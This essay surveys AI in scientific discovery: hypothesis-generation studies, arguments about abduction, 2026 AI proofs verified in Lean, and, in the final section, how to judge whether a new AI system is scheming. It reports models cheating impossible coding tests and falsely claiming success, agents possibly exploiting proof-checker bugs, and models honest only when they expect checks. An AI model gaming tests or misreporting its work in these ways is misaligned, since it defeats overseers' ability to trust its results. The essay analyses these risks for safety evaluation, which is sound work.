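Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked working scientists instead. They started with 121,640 preprints posted after 2023, mostly in biology and medicine, with smaller shares from social science and chemistry. They left out arXiv, the main preprint server for physics and computer science, because its papers make up so much of language models' training data. They found no real overlap between the preprints they used and a sample of training text.

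For each paper, a language model extracted the puzzle that the scientists had set out to solve, the background facts, and the scientists' own hypotheses. The researchers discarded any case in which the puzzle or background came too close to revealing a hypothesis. They then gave only the puzzle and background to 26 models, which proposed hypotheses. The scientists received five of these, chosen to differ from one another, and rated each for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their willingness to adopt it. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 valid sets of ratings.

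Nineteen of the 26 models were ordinary chat models, which answer directly. Their hypotheses for the same paper were more alike than those of any other group, even though the models came from different companies. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and their hypotheses covered a wider range. Differences in model size did not fully explain this. Bao and colleagues favour the explanation that reasoning lets a model consider a problem from several perspectives.

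The title somewhat overstates the evidence. The comparison between reasoning models and human scientists gave no robust result, so the study does not show that reasoning models are less varied than people. Most of the models were also from the 2025 generation or earlier.

The result about negation is clearer. A null hypothesis here is a claim that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. Scientists proposed few of these, and every model, including two research systems that could search the web, proposed even fewer. (The paper's abstract states that no model proposed them spontaneously, but the body reports that models did so rarely.) Bao and colleagues attribute this to scientists often not publishing failed experiments, which leaves null results underrepresented in the literature that models train on.

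This gap is odd because the missing ideas need no new concepts. Anyone can add a "not" to "the drug lowers blood pressure". It is harder to see when the negated claim is interesting, because that requires knowing what people in the field expect. Part of the difference may also have a simpler explanation. The scientists' hypotheses came from finished papers, and some scientists may have settled on a null hypothesis only after their data showed no effect, whereas the models had to guess in advance.

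An idea's ratings can differ from its results. *Priced Guidance* (2026) cites a 2024 study, involving more than 100 language-processing researchers, in which a language model's proposals received higher novelty ratings than people's. A 2025 follow-up found a gap between how promising the model's ideas looked and how they fared when researchers carried them out. In Bao and colleagues' study, the more an idea resembled scientists' own work, the less novel they found it, but the more willing they were to adopt it. Their willingness rose by 0.31 points for each extra point on probability and by only 0.12 for each extra point on novelty.

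### Automated judges of new ideas

A system that generated thousands of ideas would need some way to choose among them, because scientists don't have time to read them all. Bao and colleagues therefore gave three language models the same rating instructions as the scientists. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any question, so the models accounted for at most about 12% of the variation. They rated almost everything slightly above the middle of the scale. Common formulas for novelty, such as how much an idea's wording differs from the background text, did about as well as chance at picking which of two ideas a scientist found more novel.

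Training on experts' ratings helped considerably. In 69% of cases, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on part of the survey picked the idea that a biologist found more novel. For comparison, two reviewers of the same pair of conference papers agree on which is better 61% of the time, although that is a different task. Such a model learns what experts now consider novel. Bao and colleagues point out that scientific communities keep revising their standards, and a model trained on today's ratings can't be used to determine how those standards should change.

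Wang and colleagues make research ideas easier to judge by requiring a model to propose each idea with a test that could prove it wrong. Their benchmark, Lit2Test, contains 200 cases built from real papers. They compared the proposals of four leading models in pairs, 1,200 comparisons in all. They hid which model had written each proposal and showed every pair in both orders, since judges can favour whichever comes first. The four models ranked in the same order in all 10,000 resamplings of the results, and the differences came from the quality of the proposed tests, not the fluency of the writing. Lit2Test measures whether an idea is testable, so an idea that scores well may still be old or false.

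### Einstein's elevator

Several people argue that language models are the wrong kind of system to produce new concepts, so no amount of testing will turn any up. Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the most detailed version of this argument in *LLMs can’t jump*. He starts from three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished.

Induction finds a rule from many cases, such as when a power company concludes from its records that heat raises demand. Deduction applies a rule, such as when the company predicts high demand for a hot day. Abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. If demand jumps on a cool evening, an engineer might guess that the whole city is watching a football final, even though the records contain nothing about football.

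Zahavy thinks that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are structurally incapable of the kind of abduction that scientific invention requires. His case study is general relativity. Before Einstein, Newton's theory of gravity fitted nearly every measurement. Physicists had verified to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall at the same rate. The only known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which they blamed on an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error left to reduce, so nothing would have pushed it towards a new theory.

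Einstein instead imagined a physicist in a closed elevator that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor rushes up to meet them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate, as they would under gravity. Zahavy believes that Einstein could make this connection because he had felt himself fall and accelerate, whereas a language model has only descriptions of these experiences. He suggests that AI systems will need simulated worlds in which they can intervene, for example by cutting the elevator's cable to see what happens.

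爱范儿's *AI提不出下一个“王的猜想”* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind presented the paper at a leading machine-learning conference in July, when models had already proved some well-known conjectures. Those proofs do not refute the paper, because Zahavy accepts that deduction can achieve a great deal. He thinks a current model that started from Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity and might avoid his mistakes. In 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but rejected them because of a false assumption, which delayed them by two years. A computer could have searched for the false assumption by dropping each assumption in turn.

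Zahavy's position is less absolute than the word "incapable" suggests. In his account, Einstein's search for general relativity began with a conflict between Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantly at a distance, and Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism, which works through fields that spread through space. One of his concessions is that an AI system could find such a conflict by comparing texts. The conflict would be a reason to look for a new theory even when every prediction is accurate.

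Zahavy also concedes that some puzzles already test abduction. In the ARC puzzles, designed by François Chollet, a solver must infer a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Zahavy calls this an abductive leap because there are too few examples for statistics and no stated rule to apply. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 76% on the first version of these puzzles in December 2024. Zahavy replies that such puzzles involve no physical sensation, so his argument depends heavily on sensation being necessary. His evidence for that is mostly Einstein's recollections of his own thinking. He also limits his proposal to the physical sciences and allows that in mathematics the imagined experience could be of abstract structures.

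Abduction may not need a special mechanism. Ord links it to hyperpolation, his term for generalising into a dimension that the data do not span. In both, a simple hypothesis about something unobserved explains the observations, and ordinary Bayesian reasoning can weigh such hypotheses by their prior probability and their fit to the data. Ord mentions a 2012 psychology experiment in which people generalised into a new dimension in a way that agreed with Bayesian reasoning. So a statistical learner could in principle generalise this way too, but it would need to consider the right hypothesis and not treat it as almost impossible.

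### How improbable an idea is

A language model assigns some probability, however small, to every possible text, including a statement of the equivalence principle in the language of 1900. Strictly, then, the question is how often a model would write it. *Priced Guidance* offers a way to measure this by putting a price on hints. If K is the cost of a hint in bits, including an allowance for how often the model still fails with the hint, then

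$$P(\text{success without the hint}) \ge 2^{-K}$$

Suppose a model would come up with the elevator by itself once in a million attempts (about 20 bits) and, once it has the elevator, would find the theory one time in four (2 more bits). Its chance of finding the theory without help is then at least 1 in $2^{22}$, or about one in four million.

This means Hla could legitimately give the model the elevator as a hint, so long as he accounted for how much it helped. It also makes Zahavy's claim a question of degree. One success in four million attempts is useless to someone who has to read them all, but it might be enough if a computer can tell good theories from bad ones. At one success in $10^{30}$, no computer would be fast enough.

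### Imitation and trial and error

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects to how language models learn. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he wrote that researchers should build systems that can discover as people do, instead of building in what people have already discovered. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, applied this argument to models trained on human text. They argue that a system trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would explain the world in Newton's terms, and that people moved beyond each way of thinking only by testing ideas against reality.

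Books from before 1900 describe light as a wave in the ether, an invisible substance that physicists thought filled space. Pre-training is a form of supervised learning that rewards a model for predicting this text accurately, so it pushes the model towards the same error. Machina Mirabilis tends to copy old phrases, which is roughly what one would expect from Sutton's argument.

But current models are also trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which can reward a correct answer that no person ever wrote. This is the trial and error that Sutton recommends. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof as an example, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Sutton's argument is therefore strong against imitation alone but much weaker against the systems of 2026, at least where answers can be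 checked.

Trial and error works only if the model has a reasonable chance of reaching the right idea, because it is never rewarded for an answer it doesn't try. The test must also distinguish good theories from bad ones. In 1911, a system could have tested its theories of gravity against the drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had already measured. General relativity would have passed, but so would Newton's theory with an extra planet of the right size and position. Zahavy expects that a system looking for the shortest description of the data might choose the extra planet, because curved space makes the theory more complicated before it makes it simpler.

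### New language and the people who use it

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science who has followed the physicists searching for gravitational waves since the 1970s, thinks discovery happens in communities. In his 2018 book *Artifictional Intelligence*, he argues that no computer will be fully fluent in a human language unless it takes part in human society, because the people who use words give them their meanings and keep changing those meanings. When physicists argue about whether a signal is real, they also settle what will count as "real" from then on, and much of this happens in meetings and corridors before anyone publishes. On this view, a model trained on text learns a new concept only after a community has made it.

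Talkie, a model with an old training cutoff, has the vocabulary of 1930 and cannot learn from its training text what physicists began to mean by "nucleus" later in that decade. Bao and colleagues make a related point about negative results, many of which scientists know only from abandoned notebooks and laboratory conversations.

A model can nevertheless use a word that was absent from its training data. In 2020, OpenAI showed that GPT-3 could use an invented word in a sensible sentence after reading a one-line definition. A person had to supply the definition, so the result shows that models can follow a change in language but leaves open whether they can start one.

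Collins's argument also confuses having an idea with getting it accepted. Einstein formed the concept of light quanta in 1905, but most physicists rejected it for well over a decade. If a model proposed an equally good idea, scientists might also be slow to accept it for reasons that have little to do with the model's ability, since the survey suggests that they prefer ideas like their own. Collins's point about knowledge that never reaches print seems stronger, because a model cannot combine facts that nobody has written down.

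### Whether recombination is enough

Bao and colleagues conclude that systems drawing only on published literature are "condemned to recombination". It is unclear how much this limits them. In May 2026, AI disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had stood for about 80 years. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, calls this real conceptual progress because the AI introduced some small new abstractions instead of trying every possibility. Mullainathan adds that it still combined ideas from the existing mathematical literature, unlike Einstein, whose breakthrough seemed to come from nowhere. He has reason to be careful about AI and physics, because he helped find that a network trained on planetary orbits had not learned Newton's law.

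But Einstein also combined existing ideas. The geometry of curved space was half a century old when Grossmann showed him how to use it, and his model for a field theory of gravity was Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism. Even his elevator thought experiment combined two facts that every physicist already knew, that a floor can accelerate and that all bodies fall at the same rate. Ord's category of new dimensions still partly fits the result, because every earlier theory had fixed the curvature of space at zero and Einstein's made it a variable. It is less clear that any step he took to reach that result was more than a very unlikely combination of existing ideas.

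If so, the main difficulty is judging the quality of ideas, as Ord saw. It is severe because 100,000 known ideas can form about 5 billion pairs and more than 160 trillion groups of three. Nothing like a proof checker could test the equivalence principle in 1907, and astronomers first measured the bending of starlight it implied twelve years later, during an eclipse.

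## 2026: AI answers to open problems and how they were checked

A computer can often check a finished mathematical proof within a day, while it may be years before a new physical theory can be decisively tested. AI systems produced many proofs in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

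The speed of the change surprised mathematicians. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in July an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939, and that others had verified the answer by the next morning. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* describes a reported solution to an even more famous problem, about the equations of fluid motion.

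### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane. If true, the hypothesis would limit, as tightly as possible, how much the number of primes below a given size can differ from its expected value.

In August 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model, to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic says the attempt failed, but Claude made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros are where Riemann expected them. Claude drew on decades of their research to raise that figure to 67.2%.

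On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had found with Claude. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, it came with a four-page announcement but no paper. The proof existed only as source code for Lean, a proof assistant. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line a second without stopping.

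Lean, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates to 2013, makes that reading unnecessary. The author writes every step of the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks it. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof or on understanding why it works.

Even so, the fact that some Lean code passes does not establish that a famous theorem is true. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, sets out four questions to ask first, especially if an AI system wrote the code:

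1. Does the theorem in the code match the theorem in words?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that theorem, and not some other one?
4. Is the proof valid?

A computer can answer the last three, but the first usually needs a person. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when n is 3 or more. Someone who writes this in Lean for all "natural numbers" gets a false statement, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. This mistake does little harm because a false statement has no proof, but a mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous because Lean will accept a proof of the easier statement.

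For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all four questions one day after the release. The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and number theorists had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same proof file. Two separate tools confirmed that the file proves exactly the theorem stated in Mathlib, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

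Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that nanoda, one of the independently written checkers, took less than half an hour to check the proof. Rubinstein ran nanoda again on his own university's computers. It checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the main results depend and found no errors.

### Bugs in the checker

A kernel is a program and can have bugs. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that for many years people found very few bugs that could make a kernel accept a false proof. In 2026, AI models became good at finding them. Some people then worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a proof, which is harder. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

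The usual defence is to run several checkers by different authors and hope they don't share a bug. Breitner wanted something stronger, so he supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, this guarantee assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and it covers the checker's method but not the compiler that turns the checker into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a language with a different compiler. Both versions accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

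Claude wrote the checker con-leche, which accepted the Riemann proof that Claude had helped to find, but con-leche was not the only checker to accept it. Lean's official kernel, nanoda and other independent checkers also accepted the proof directly, so an error would have to go undetected by all of them. The official kernel also checked the argument that con-leche is sound.

### VP ≠ VNP and the invariant subspace problem

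Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. It had been open since the late 1970s and compares two quantities that anyone can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d) they are

$$\text{determinant} = ad - bc, \qquad \text{permanent} = ad + bc$$

For larger tables, the permanent and the determinant are both long sums of the same products, except that half of the determinant's terms have a minus sign. A table with 20 rows and 20 columns has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The minus signs allow a shortcut, so a standard method finds the determinant with a few thousand multiplications. The new theorem proves that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the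 table's size. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs came with versions in Lean.

On 2 December, Anthropic posted a paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. A subspace is invariant under an operator if the operator maps it into itself, as a rotation of ordinary space does with its axis. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the whole space and the single point zero. The paper answers no by constructing an operator that has none. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed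 proof checkers.

The paper is five pages long, so specialists can also read it, unlike the first Riemann proof, whose 17 million lines nobody will read.

### Regenerating the seeds

A proof checker can't help with a historical question, such as where a set of numbers came from. Widely used US standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects messages and signatures, include several unexplained "seed" numbers. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied them for a standard adopted in 2000, and some people suspected it had chosen seeds that would produce codes it could break. People had searched for the seeds' origin by following an NSA employee's recollection that they came from a joke phrase.

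In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal model had found the real source of the NIST elliptic curve seeds in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Anyone can test this by rerunning the generator and comparing the numbers. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, ran this check and describes the match in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

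A match like this is very strong evidence that the generator produced the seed. Each seed is 160 bits long, which allows about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible values. Even if Claude had tried 10²⁷ ways of starting a generator, the probability of matching a given seed by chance would be less than one in 10²¹. The match makes a back door much less plausible but does not completely rule it out, because somebody could have rerun the generator until it gave a seed they liked.

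The answer was probably not strictly new to humans, because whoever ran the generator knew how they had done it. The question is like the one about the driver who died in a collision, except that here the evidence survived.

### 4,000 problems and 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October is more useful than famous successes for judging how often a model fails, because the company also disclosed how many problems it had tried. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that each result took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of its chatbot.

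| | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a solution or progress | 372 |
| Manuscripts | 722 |
| Manuscripts with some Lean code | about 45% |
| Manuscripts withdrawn within a day | 3 |
| Manuscripts revised within a day | 14 |

TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gives the number of problems. The model therefore produced results on about 9% of them, some of which were only partial progress. This is remarkable for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, but it doesn't show what the model did on the other 3,600 or so. Its claims of success were highly reliable if it reported failure on all of those, but if it wrote a confident proof for each, more than nine in ten of its claims were wrong and somebody had to weed them out.

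Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. None of the three had Lean code, which would have caught the error if it had covered that argument.

Of the about 400 manuscripts without code, three were withdrawn. That is less than 1%, but it is only a lower limit on the error rate, because nobody could read 400 research papers in a day. Qualified readers are also scarce. In *Mathslopapocalypse*, Grossman (2026) reports asking a specialist how many people in the world could understand her work, and she answered "Maybe 20 or 30".

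Lean code did not always settle whether the others were correct. The Xena blog's author counts 290 theorems with code and finds that for around 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything. For many of the remaining papers, nobody had systematically worked through the four questions by mid-November, although the blog's author sees no reason to expect failures.

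Even compiling the code can be difficult, so an answer that is checkable in principle can go unchecked for weeks. When Anthropic asked the same author to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, compiling the 13 million lines took more memory than his computer had. He made no claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Whether the theorem is the one announced

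Even experts can find it hard to tell whether the code states the right theorem. In October, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. Yang–Mills theory is part of physicists' standard account of elementary particles, and they had used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically consistent.

OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five experts, who withheld it from publication while they reviewed it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), they explain that a computer can check whether the formal proof is valid, but not whether it proves the theorem OpenAI announced. The company's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. In an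 earlier statement, Douglas and colleagues say this work mainly involved comparing the definitions in the code with those that physicists and mathematicians use.

The Xena blog describes a case where nobody may have made this comparison. The company Axiom Math released a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, which fit into none of the regular families. The blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. He says the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A mistaken definition would probably have made the list of groups wrong, and therefore impossible to prove.

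### Designing proteins

A mathematical answer and its proof can both be text, but a new protein has to work in a test tube. Proteins are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 100 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences. Very few fold into a shape that sticks to a chosen target, such as a molecule on the surface of a cell.

Biologists usually design such binders with specialised models. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its general-purpose models could design them by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets. UA.News reports in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026) that about 11% of the designs bound. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so the 11% does not measure the language model's contribution alone.

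For a laboratory, this is a good rate. If each design has an independent 11% chance, 26 designs give a 95% chance of at least one binder:

$$1 - 0.89^{26} \approx 0.95$$

A single untested design would fail almost nine times in ten. The designs already drew on the model's reasoning and the specialised models' choices, but it still took an experiment to find out which ones worked.

### How new the ideas were

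A new proof may consist mostly of existing ideas. The Yang–Mills proof is the clearest example. In the 1980s, the Polish mathematician Tadeusz Bałaban wrote more than ten papers towards constructing the theory but did not finish. In Nauka w Polsce's *Matematyk* (2026), Wojciech Dybalski, a mathematical physicist in Poznań, says he regularly heard at conferences that someone ought to complete Bałaban's work. He says nobody could, because studying the papers and putting them in order would have taken decades.

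AI did this part and connected Bałaban's methods with others. A second pair of researchers, Alpöge and Ethan Sussman, independently used AI to develop the same methods. Dybalski thinks that if anyone deserves the prize for this problem, it is Bałaban. The committee also found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work it relies on.

The proof covers only half of the prize problem. The other half, the mass gap, would explain why massless gluons can form particles with mass. Dybalski says nobody yet has an idea how to approach it. AI may have been able to complete the first half because a person had already laid out most of a route, but one example is not enough to establish that.

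Some mathematicians recognised their own work in OpenAI's manuscripts. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a trick he has used several times, which replaces a geometric space with a related object from another field. The trick and two papers that use it appear in the solutions to two of OpenAI's problems, which he considers as far apart as problems can be. He still calls the solutions deeply creative. He had known the trick for years, and the model's contribution was finding that it worked on these problems. Another contributor, Tim Santens, had considered one of the results "complete science fiction".

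Other cases look more original. Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that the proof uses a method no human had thought of, and that experts think the method may have further uses.

It is too early to tell how original the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is. With the help of AI, Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the proof that includes a list of the published results it uses. His draft still depends on thirteen statements that it does not prove, and it relies on the Lean code for some of what it needs. So people know the hypothesis is true but are still working out why.

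djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results on the 300 most discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. One might have expected AI to find mainly counterexamples, because a computer can try one candidate after another.

Most of this evidence suggests that AI is very good at recombining existing ideas, so it remains doubtful whether it can form new concepts. But when AI finds a combination that specialists missed for decades, it still goes beyond what any of them knew.

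### From checkable to uncheckable tasks

These results show that a model trained on human text can produce knowledge that people did not already have. No one had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Many people had guessed that it was true, so a model that answered "true" without a proof would have shown nothing. Watson and Chollet's prediction that language models need a direct equivalent in their training data holds only if a known trick from an unrelated field counts as one.

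It does not follow that the same models are reliable where nothing can check them, because the answers that made the news had first passed a check. Let p be the share of a model's answers that are right. Suppose a checker accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. Then the share of right answers among those it accepts is

$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

Suppose a checker accepts every right answer (a = 1) and one in a million wrong ones (b = 0.000001). Even if the model is right only once in 1,000 attempts (p = 0.001), 99.9% of the accepted answers will be right. This accuracy is mostly due to the checker. Without a checker, users receive everything the model writes, and the share of right answers is p.

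Training gives a second reason for caution. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raises p on problems whose answers a checker can verify. It may also raise p on other problems, but only through generalization, and no reward corrects the model if it learns to do something else on them. The 2026 proofs are therefore the best available evidence of what models can do with a checker, but much weaker evidence of what they do without one.

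Still, there is a serious case that the ability transfers. A checker can only accept or reject what a model gives it, so checking doesn't explain how the model found a proof. If OpenAI had generated a billion attempts per problem, luck and filtering might account for the results. But it used one prompt and a few hours of computing for most problems, so the model must have had a substantial chance of being right each time.

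A long proof also demands good judgment along the way. If a model makes an uncorrected mistake in 1% of its steps, a proof of 1,000 steps will be free of mistakes about once in 23,000 attempts. For an even chance, the rate must be below 0.07%. A model that writes long correct proofs must therefore notice most of its own errors before anyone else sees them. Ord thought judging quality would be the harder part for AI, and here the model seems to do a good deal of it. (The argument is weaker if the model could run Lean while it worked, because Lean would then have caught some of the errors.)

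The skill is probably not specific to mathematics. General-purpose models also traced the seeds, which required investigating old software, and designed proteins, which required knowledge of biology. A habit of testing each step and discarding the bad ones would help with almost any long chain of reasoning. In the terms of Lang and colleagues' theorem, an argument in an unchecked field may have neighbours among the proofs that a checker has already labelled, if the network represents a gap in reasoning the same way in both. People trust one another in a similar way, and will consider an unchecked argument from a mathematician with a long record of correct proofs.

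The same projects contain some evidence against this. The computer-checked steps of the Yang–Mills proof were correct from the start, but the committee found a theorem that was slightly too weak and missing credit for earlier work, neither of which a proof checker tests. Many of OpenAI's Lean files were sound but proved less than the paper's main result. Some of this reflects the company's haste more than the model's ability, since people decided what to release and when. But it is also what one would expect if quality is lower in the parts that aren't checked.

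Transfer also seems more likely for some uncheckable tasks than for others. An argument too long for anyone to formalise still consists of steps that a careful reasoner can test one at a time. An estimate of whether a new AI system is scheming depends more on facts about that system, and sound reasoning from a false premise will not reveal that the premise is false. The protein designs posed a mild form of this problem. The models could reason about how a chain might fold and bind, but the result depended on facts about the molecule, and about 89% of the designs failed.

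## 2026: judging answers that nothing can check

An AI company has to decide whether its next system is safe before it can find out, and it has no safe way to check its answer comparable to a proof checker or a laboratory test. Anthropic describes a model that could take extremely harmful actions but generally avoids them in controlled lab settings, and asks what would make anyone comfortable releasing it widely.

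Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, treat the safety estimate as the product of a whole research programme, in which each generation of AI agents does much of the safety research on the next. Agent 0 provides the evidence that Agent 1 is not scheming, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and people hand over more of the work each time. The plan can fail even if Agent 0 is not scheming, because the research may look convincing but contain errors that nobody notices. Small risks also add up along the chain. If each estimate has an independent 2% chance of passing a scheming system, the chance that at least one of ten passes one is about 18%.

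### The true task and the training proxy

The company wants to train its agents to do this research well, but it cannot reliably reward good work when its own judgment of the work is flawed. It can instead train them on a task that is easier to score. Bowkis and colleagues call this easier task the training proxy and the task that matters the true task. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Anyone can score those predictions by running the tests.

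An agent that predicts the results well may have learned what makes models honest or dishonest, which would help it design experiments. For its success to carry over, three claims must hold:

1. Agents that do well on the proxy also do well on the true task.
2. This link survives the move from training to actual use.
3. The agent's performance survives that move too.

Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the last two, because a company can keep training an agent on data from actual use. (That remedy still needs some way to score the agent's work, so it helps more with the proxy than with the true task.)

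The first claim is harder to establish. Suppose the existing tests use questions whose answers the testers know, and a model is honest only when it predicts that its answers will be checked. The model would pass every test, and an agent could predict its scores perfectly while learning nothing about how it behaves when it predicts no check.

One way to measure the link is to compare the experiments designed by agents with high and low proxy scores. This requires graders who already know which models are dishonest, because a good experiment is one that exposes hidden dishonesty. Models made dishonest on purpose would help only if they resemble models that became dishonest without anyone intending it.

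A different problem with training on human ratings is that it can leave in the errors reviewers miss. Suppose 100 research reports contain ten errors that reviewers can spot and five that they can't. Training for approval removes the ten, so the reports now look flawless to the reviewers, but the other five remain. Training may even add more errors that reviewers can't spot if they make a report more persuasive.

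Models from early 2026 already gave misleading reports on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The developers could tell these reports were false because they knew the tasks were impossible.

### Ten papers that agree

A company can draw the wrong conclusion from a set of papers even if each one is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system is not scheming. Together, the papers are much weaker evidence if they all depend on the same assumption.

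Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the system is scheming, and each paper reports one test. A system that isn't scheming always passes, while a scheming one has a 50% chance of passing each test. If there are ten tests and they are independent, a scheming system has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing them all. Ten passes would therefore reduce the company's estimate from 20% to about 0.02%.

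Now suppose all ten papers rely on one theory of how AI systems come to behave as they do. There is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and in that case a scheming system passes every test. If the theory is right, it passes each test with probability 4/9. Each test by itself is exactly as strong as before, since

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{4}{9} = 0.5$$

But the probability that a scheming system passes all of k tests is now

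$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{4}{9}\right)^k$$

which never falls below 10%.

| Papers, all reassuring | Suspicion left if independent | Suspicion left if they share the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.4% |
| 100 | practically zero | 2.4% |

With ten papers, the real risk is about a hundred times what the company would calculate if it treated them as independent. Another ninety papers of the same sort would hardly reduce the risk, but one equally strong test that did not depend on the theory would halve it. The problem is hard to see in any two papers, because the real and calculated risks for them are almost the same.

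AI research may be especially prone to such overlaps. The agents share weights, training data and often a reward model, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Human reviewers share blind spots, and papers reuse one another's methods. Some overlaps are obvious, but others may be unknown, and new ones can appear suddenly. If a new system learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't do this fails at once.

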